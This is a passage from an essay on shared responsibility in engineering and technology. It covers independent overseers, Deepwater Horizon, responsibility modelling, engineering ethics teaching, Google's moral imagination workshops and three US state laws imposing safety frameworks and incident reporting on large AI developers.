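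The commission recommended one office of the kind Thompson has in mind, a national intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordinating the agencies. But the director never received enough authority over budgets and staff to do the job. An official in that position risks becoming a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

The co-chair's fear of a split was reasonable. In 2009 Congress set up a commission to investigate the financial crisis. The commission made some effort to identify the people and institutions responsible, and it divided along party lines. Its minority objected to the length of the list, writing that "when everything is important, nothing is". Thompson would rather give such work to experts and citizens than to partisan politicians.

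### Independence and knowledge

Thompson requires overseers to be independent and knowledgeable. An overseer who is both cannot easily plead compulsion or ignorance as an excuse. But the two requirements conflict, because overseers learn much of what they need to know from years of working in an organisation and from friends who still work there. Those friendships make it harder to criticise the organisation.

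Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded in April 2010. Eleven workers died, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped. The agency that regulated offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it. Some of its senior officials accepted perks from the oil industry and could expect jobs there later. After the spill, the government split the agency into three parts to separate regulation from promotion.

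The split could not remove the conflict between knowledge and independence, because most people who understand drilling well enough to regulate it have worked alongside the people they regulate. Thompson therefore supports adding a citizens' advisory council, like the one set up in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Its members would know less about drilling than the regulators, but care more about its effects on residents and be more willing to challenge the experts.

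Thompson takes another example from the financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they wanted to sell, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing its clients. The US Senate voted for an independent board that would choose which agency rated each new security. The banks would still have paid, but could no longer have shopped around for a favourable rating. Congress dropped the proposal from the final law. Thompson likes the design because the board would have removed the agencies' reason to do their work badly, without repeating that work itself.

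### Character, procedure and institutions

Overseers are one way to deal with the problem of many hands. In *Risk and Responsibility* (2013), van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist consider three approaches and conclude that some combination of them is probably necessary.

- **Responsibility as a virtue.** People of good character notice risks, act without waiting for somebody else and put things right when they go wrong. This requires moral education, and organisations that do not punish people for using it.
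- **A fair procedure.** People who disagree about what responsibility means may still agree on a fair way to divide it. This requires them to respect one another's views.
- **Institutional design.** New roles, such as a safety officer or a government inspectorate, limit the harm that people do together without intending it. This requires somebody with the authority to create the roles.

The emphasis on virtue recalls the heroic engineer, but van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist do not expect character to be enough. They cite the philosopher Larry May, who argued that a group shapes its members' beliefs and can encourage or obstruct responsible behaviour. They also admit that even people with a good upbringing can hide behind a large organisation.

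Neelke Doorn's *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011) develops the procedural approach for research networks, where organisations cooperate but nobody is in overall charge. Doorn borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens with different moral outlooks could support the same basic rules, each for their own reasons. Researchers first look for a division of responsibilities that they can defend to one another. Each then checks whether it fits their own moral views. Two norms make the result fair. Everyone with a reasonable stake must take part or be represented, and participants must learn to see their colleagues' views as legitimate even when they disagree.

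Doorn tried this with a Dutch project that was developing wireless sensors to monitor people with chronic lung disease at home. Its partners were universities, small companies, industrial research institutes and a rehabilitation centre. Eight of the project's researchers used laptops, on which they could write anonymously, to assign moral issues from a list to different parts of the project. At first they spread the issues widely across the partners. After discussing the results, they repeated the exercise and assigned more of the issues to the project's management and the clinical partner. Soon afterwards the team met to plan trials with patients in more detail.

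Some participants concluded from this outcome that ethics was everybody's job, and others that management or the clinical partner should coordinate it. Doorn acknowledges that any structured discussion might have had the same effect, and that having an ethicist at project meetings had probably already made the researchers more attentive. The patients who would wear the sensors did not attend. Still, eight people noticed work that nobody had been doing, which is a useful result for one workshop.

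Udo Pesch, a philosopher of technology, thinks engineers also need someone to answer to. Their work draws on the market, science and the state, but none of these gives them a settled way to examine the values built into their designs, so they fall back on the routines of their professional networks. Pesch proposes "accountability forums" in which engineers would have to explain their choices. The university fund that questioned the chemists at Twente about their plastic worked rather like such a forum, but it could withhold money, which a new forum might not be able to do.

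### Mapping who owes what to whom

Responsibility modelling is a more technical method for finding duties that nobody has taken on. *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems* (Greenwood and Sommerville, 2011) defines a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state of affairs while respecting legal, professional and social norms. An analyst draws a diagram of the people and organisations involved, their responsibilities, and the information or equipment they need. For every link between organisations, the analyst then asks what would happen, and who would be liable, if the duty was performed or the resource supplied early, late or never, if either was insufficient or impaired, if the responsible party tried and failed, or if the arrangement changed.

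Greenwood and Sommerville tried the method at a company of about 30 people that ran a monitoring system for an oil firm and was considering moving it to Amazon's cloud service. They found 14 risks. One was that the support manager would still have to resolve customers' problems promptly but would depend on Amazon's staff and machines to do it. Another was that Amazon might withdraw a service that the company had already promised to customers. Greenwood and Sommerville interviewed only six people, all from the company, because they did not have permission to speak to its suppliers or customers. The case shows that the method can find risks, but not whether it finds more than an experienced manager would.

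A map also cannot make anyone accept a duty. Doorn describes the construction of a television tower in Texas in 1982. The antenna's last section had microwave baskets on its side that got in the way of the lifting cables. The riggers, who were hoisting the sections into place, asked the firm that had designed the antenna for help, but it declined. They asked to take the baskets off, but the firm refused because it had been held liable after an earlier crew put some back badly. The riggers then designed an extension for the lifting point without an engineer. They asked the firm to review their plans, but it refused again because commenting might have made it liable for an accident. The extension's bolts failed and five people died. Later analysis showed that the riggers had underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven and the bolts had only half the strength they should have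 had.

Both firms knew before the lift that no engineer had checked the plans. The people with the right knowledge kept quiet because they feared that speaking up would make them liable. To prevent such an accident, somebody would have had to change the contract or the law.

### Teaching engineers about institutions

The engineering ethicist Joseph Herkert distinguishes microethics, which concerns the decisions of individual engineers, from macroethics, which concerns the profession's collective responsibilities and society's decisions about technology. He first encountered the terms in an essay by John Ladd. In *Where did you get that made up?*, Herkert gives examples of both from his years as a consulting engineer in the 1970s. The microethical problems he saw were colleagues ignoring surveying errors, concealing mistakes in electrical substations and adjusting cost estimates to win business.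 His introduction to macroethics was a lecture on "public acceptance" of nuclear power, in which the speaker dismissed opponents as fanatics duped by Communists and others. A few years later, the speaker's company abandoned a nuclear plant on which it had spent $2.5 billion.

One of the books Herkert taught from describes a power line that engineers routed across farmland using a numerical method that gave farmland an "avoidance" value of zero. An engineer could have done every calculation honestly and still sent the line through a farmer's best field. Her work would raise few microethical concerns, but there would still be the macroethical questions of who had set the value at zero and whether the farmers had any say.

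Eddie Conlon and Henk Zandvoort argued in 2011 that engineering courses still treated engineers almost entirely as individual agents, despite years of criticism. They wanted students to learn how laws, markets and political decisions limit what engineers can do, and how people might change them. Zandvoort had earlier written that good engineers need good laws. A class on the Texas tower could ask which liability rule or contract would have made it sensible for the antenna firm to review the plans. Students may learn only that the system is to blame, as Kline found when his students read Vaughan on Challenger. A teacher can reduce that risk by asking them to draft a better contract.

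There is little evidence about whether this teaching changes what engineers do. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), most computing ethics courses rely on indirect measures such as students' reports of their satisfaction and awareness. In one set of courses, 85 per cent of students agreed that a guest lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it discussed, but this does not show what they would do under pressure from a manager.

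*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) measures something closer to readiness to act. Students who had taken a computing ethics course scored higher on "personal effectiveness" and "system responsiveness", which roughly concern whether they can make a difference and whether institutions will respond. These differences remained after adjusting for demographics and student status. Taking a course was much more weakly associated with valuing ethics training, and not clearly associated with valuing marginalised people's perspectives. Overall, students still rated technical training as more important than ethics training. As with the survey of working engineers, self-selection could explain the differences.

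### Google's moral imagination workshops

Google has tried to change how whole teams think about their work. Between 2019 and 2025 it held more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), Lange, Keeling and colleagues say the aim is to make ethics part of how engineers understand their job. They point out that an engineer who takes an ethics course without her team may still be unable to persuade them.

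In a typical workshop, a team first discusses the values behind its project. It then reads a story set five or ten years in the future, in which its technology has caused some difficulty. Members argue from the positions of different people the technology affects, weigh the conflicts they find, and then write "responsibility objectives" for the project.

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 kinds of failure in these workshops. In one session, a senior manager spoke first, presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat while others were meant to be reflecting alone. His junior colleagues said little. The facilitators collected written answers before the next discussion and invited the junior engineers to speak. By the afternoon, the junior engineers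 were challenging him. In another session, a facilitator made a technical mistake, and several engineers visibly lost interest until her colleague admitted the error.

The facilitators noticed that teams tended to keep discussing their objectives after the workshops if they had written them into their ordinary project plans. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. Teams close to a launch often postponed taking part, although they may have needed the workshops most at that point.

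These are the impressions of people who designed and ran the workshops. Every team had volunteered, and nobody systematically recorded whether teams met their objectives. In 2023 Lange and colleagues mentioned separate research to measure whether the method worked, but their 2026 paper still lists the lack of formal outcome measures as a limitation. The workshops may well have improved some products. Google tracks many figures and could find out, for instance by comparing the design changes made by teams that attended with those made by similar teams on a waiting list.

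### Three state laws on AI developers

The workshops were voluntary, but three US states have imposed legal duties on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks. In California, a framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, and how it ensures its staff follow the framework. The company must then follow its framework. This gives the state something definite to enforce, but the company writes the standard. A cautious developer that promises a great deal therefore risks more penalties than one that promises little.

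The laws also require companies to report serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days after a company discovers an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York generally allows 72 hours. A shorter deadline gives the authorities a better chance to warn others, though the first report will probably contain less about the cause.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) described as a first among state laws. California only requires a company to explain how it uses outside evaluators. Auditors face the conflict that Thompson describes, because the people who know enough to examine a frontier model have often worked for its developer or hope to work for it again.

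These duties fall on companies rather than named people. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments replaced much of that version with wording closer to California's. A company can name the responsible official in its framework, but it could also describe a committee.

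If a developer promises in its framework to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, then releases one without testing it, California could fine the company up to $1 million, which is very little for a firm of that size. Under the law, the public would not learn who should have ordered the test or who could have delayed the release. States could fill this gap without threatening anybody with prison, by requiring developers to state which office carries out each promise in their frameworks and whether that office can stop a release.

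### More hands and more paperwork

An obvious objection to most of these proposals is that they add people to a problem caused by having too many. Thompson admits the irony but replies that the new people would have oversight as their only job, so they could not use a sales target or a deadline as an excuse. He also sees that overseers might need overseers of their own, with no obvious place to stop, so he prefers bodies that work side by side on different tasks, with rules about which one takes priority when they disagree.

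That reply works only if the new office has some power. Adding an engineer who can stop a release gives the public another chance to be protected, as Mohsen and Naumov's work on peer oversight suggests. An adviser who can only comment adds little protection, and other people may check less carefully because they assume the adviser has already checked.

The more serious worry is that ethics becomes paperwork. Lange and colleagues found that some engineers came to the workshops expecting ethics to get in their way, often because they had recently had mandatory training or received ethics review recommendations they could not apply. They also warn that a company can welcome ethical discussion as "good for the product" without changing the product's direction. But most of the AI ethics workers who discussed compulsory review with Ali and colleagues liked it. A form can help if someone with authority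 has to read it before work continues.

BP's written plan for dealing with an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico included measures to protect walruses, which do not live there. A local fisherman on a citizens' council would probably have noticed that mistake, but he would have been less likely to notice the flawed cement in the well. The regulator needed its own engineers to find that.
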